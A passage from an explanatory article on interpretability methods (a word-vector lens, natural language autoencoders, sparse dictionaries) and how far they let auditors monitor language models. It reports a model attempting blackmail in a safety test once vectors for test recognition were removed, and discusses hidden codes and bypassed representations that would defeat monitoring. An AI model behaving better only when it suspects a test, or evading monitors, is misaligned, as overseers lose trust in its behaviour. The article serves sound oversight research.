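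| Continuing the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The first four results would pass the shop's intervention test. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such as the spider, replacing that step with another changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These words produce a surprisingly large share of the effect. The researchers built vectors for the unstated step without using the lens, then split each into a combination of 25 word vectors, which accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the word-vector part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the word vectors from changing as a result.

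The last row of the table shows a bypass. The lens shows "Spanish" while the model continues the passage, but changing it to "French" has no effect, so the model must be getting the language from somewhere else. An auditor who saw the correct word would have no reason to suspect this. In a similar test, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed its answer from 46 to 65.

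The word vectors never account for more than 10% of the variation in whole activations. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word vectors at each position. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice exam questions and find answers in a passage, but it failed almost completely at questions with an unstated intermediate step. The removal hurt its performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text held the intermediate steps.

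The list of words is therefore a readable intermediate representation for some tasks and is largely irrelevant to others. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need it. They warn that a harmful habit might become automatic enough to bypass it, so they don't consider monitoring the list sufficient for safety.

### How far the word lists can be trusted

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* at Anthropic's invitation. He finds the evidence that models store intermediate steps strong, but thinks the lens is a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. For example, it could miss a model's vector for twenty-two if the model's vocabulary has only single digits.

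The representation of "spider" might contain part of the representation of "8", in which case swapping in "ant" would insert the answer directly. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda accepts this argument, although the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

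He is less sure about the role of English. English words may rank higher in the lens simply because their vectors are longer, and the vectors for "big" and 大 may overlap because the words mean the same thing. The same doubts apply to the logit lens that Wendler and colleagues used. These doubts matter less for the claim that languages share features, since Lindsey and colleagues found the shared features with a different method.

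Researchers have also used the lens to study safety tests. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario that gave it the opportunity. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. They conclude that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour. But removing the vectors also reduced how often the model wrote that the scenario was a test, from 71% of runs to 3%. Nanda points out that what a model writes affects what it does next, so the increase in blackmail may be partly due to the absence of those statements rather than to a change in an unspoken belief.

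*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the word vectors on 19 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice at least 92% of the time. The basic method therefore works outside Anthropic's models, but showing that a model uses "spider" to count legs is much harder than making it more likely to produce the word.

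Even an accurate list can leave out how its items are related. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear with nothing to connect them. Steerling's list of concepts has the same weakness.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Sentences can express those relations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models that translate activations into English and back. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and teaches the reconstructor to rebuild activations from them more accurately.

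The score is the share of variation explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two models first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. This brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

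The descriptions have helped to solve problems in trained models. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, and often before anything in the prompt suggested that the user spoke Russian. This led Anthropic to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

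Researchers can also intervene by editing a description, reconstructing the activation from both versions, and adding the difference to the model's activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", about half the attempts succeeded, and some of the lines were garbled. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. This result is more informative than the rhyme result because the edit didn't mention the number it was supposed to produce.

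In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the information there.

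### What a good reconstruction proves

Suppose a description of an activation in the shop's assistant gives the date a customer bought a kettle as 3 March, when the activation represents 2 March. The reconstructor might still produce almost the right vector, because the rest of the description is correct. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by making one claim in each description false. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals. A false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, while using a different activation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. Reconstruction is therefore a good way to match a description to its activation, but a very poor way to detect a single error in the description.

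A whole description can be wrong too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which the initial summaries consisted of implausible statements. After training, the verbalizer and reconstructor reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal pair, but 99.3% of the verbalizer's statements were implausible. This is possible because each statement only has to stand for the same thing in both models. If the verbalizer wrote "a storm at sea" whenever a customer wanted a refund, the reconstructor could learn to produce the refund activations from that phrase. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

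Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the models weren't relying much on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect a code like the storm, because the storm would still be in the description after any of these changes.

They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that this kind of test can't establish whether a claim is true of the activation, because it measures only whether the reconstructor depends on the claim. "The customer is polite" might be true but make no difference to the reconstruction, and "3 March", though false, might still help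 the reconstructor by indicating a date in early March.

More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. In Anthropic's models, the verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in other models, unsupported details became more common with training. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every measure improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

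Two changes to training partly remedy this. Lek and colleagues trained on the range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one, which limited the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate when done briefly at the end of training, but vague and hedged when done throughout. Both the measurement and this remedy work best for claims about the text, which an auditor could check by reading it. Claims about the model, such as that it suspects it is being tested, are more valuable, but there is no text to check them against.

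Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. The descriptions can therefore suggest what to investigate, but an auditor could not rely on them as a record. Producing them also takes a lot of computation, since writing hundreds of tokens about each activation becomes impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

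### Where to make the cut

Even with better tools for reading activations, an auditor would still have to decide which ones to read. In an ordinary Transformer, everything the upper layers use to predict the next token comes from the activations of all tokens at one layer, say layer 50 of 100. But these activations include a long vector for every token in the text, so together they may be close to a complete copy of the input. They are also the sole channel for only that one prediction. When the model processes the token it has just written, the lower layers can look back at their own earlier activations, so information about the question can reach the new token without passing through the old activations at layer 50. A reply of 200 tokens therefore involves 200 transfers from the lower layers to the upper ones, and an auditor cannot check them all before the reply begins.

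Layers also differ in content. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranks 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. An auditor who read only one layer might find a correct intermediate result and miss an error in the next. Bazzani and Mossing had models conceal a secret word and found that some words were easier to recover from early layers than from the layer their verbalizer had learned to describe. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once helped with these words. However, its reward still came from reconstructing a single layer, so training did little to encourage it to report information that didn't help with that reconstruction.

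Analysis and generation also overlap. By the end of the first line of a couplet, a model may already have chosen the rhyme for the second, so the same activations contain both an interpretation of what it has read and a plan for what to write. The best evidence for a natural division comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found three bands of layers that resemble two stages with a representation between them. The lens shows little of interest in roughly the first third of the layers, concepts that persist from token to token in the middle band, and the next token in the last few layers.

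The boundaries may not be general, though. Gurnee and colleagues say they located the upper boundary after examining the data, without a principled definition. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a critic named Hoel objects that open models show no clear three-part structure when examined with Anthropic's own code. Even where the bands are clear, the model goes through all of them again for each token.

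### Features, names and concepts without words

The features in a sparse dictionary also depend on how large the researchers make it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about a million features, had one for San Francisco. A dictionary of 4 million had two, and one of 34 million had eleven. The features also vary with the random values used to start training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different starting values, and only about 30% of the features matched.

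When a larger dictionary only adds detail to a smaller one, both can be accurate, as a city map and a street map can. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is representing San Francisco then doesn't need a unique list of features, and can test the features already found by intervening on them. But even a large dictionary can lack features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model may therefore be representing a borough even when no feature for it is active.

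People name a feature after looking at examples, so the name can fit those examples and fail on others. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but didn't respond to "short", because a more specific feature for "short" responded instead. A record that relied on the first feature would be wrong about that word. A few examples that fit the name wouldn't reveal the error, but testing the name on new examples could. The J-lens doesn't require naming vectors afterwards, because each one belongs to a word from the start. However, that word indicates what the vector tends to make the model write, which may differ from what the vector represents.

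Some of a model's concepts may have no name in any language. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide up the world differently, so forcing a model's concepts into existing words will distort them. This would limit the J-lens and the verbalizers most, because both produce ordinary words. It would also affect dictionaries, since a person who saw no pattern in a feature's examples might dismiss the feature as noise.

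They propose inventing new words. They trained a new word's embedding while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and showed that such words could control the length of a model's answers or make its guesses more varied. People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts too. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters. All four did better on new positions afterward.

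The researchers could tell whether the grandmasters had understood because a strong program can score the moves in a chess position. Similarly, an auditor would need an agreed way to decide when a new word in a language model applies to an input. Being able to use the word to make the model's answers longer isn't enough.
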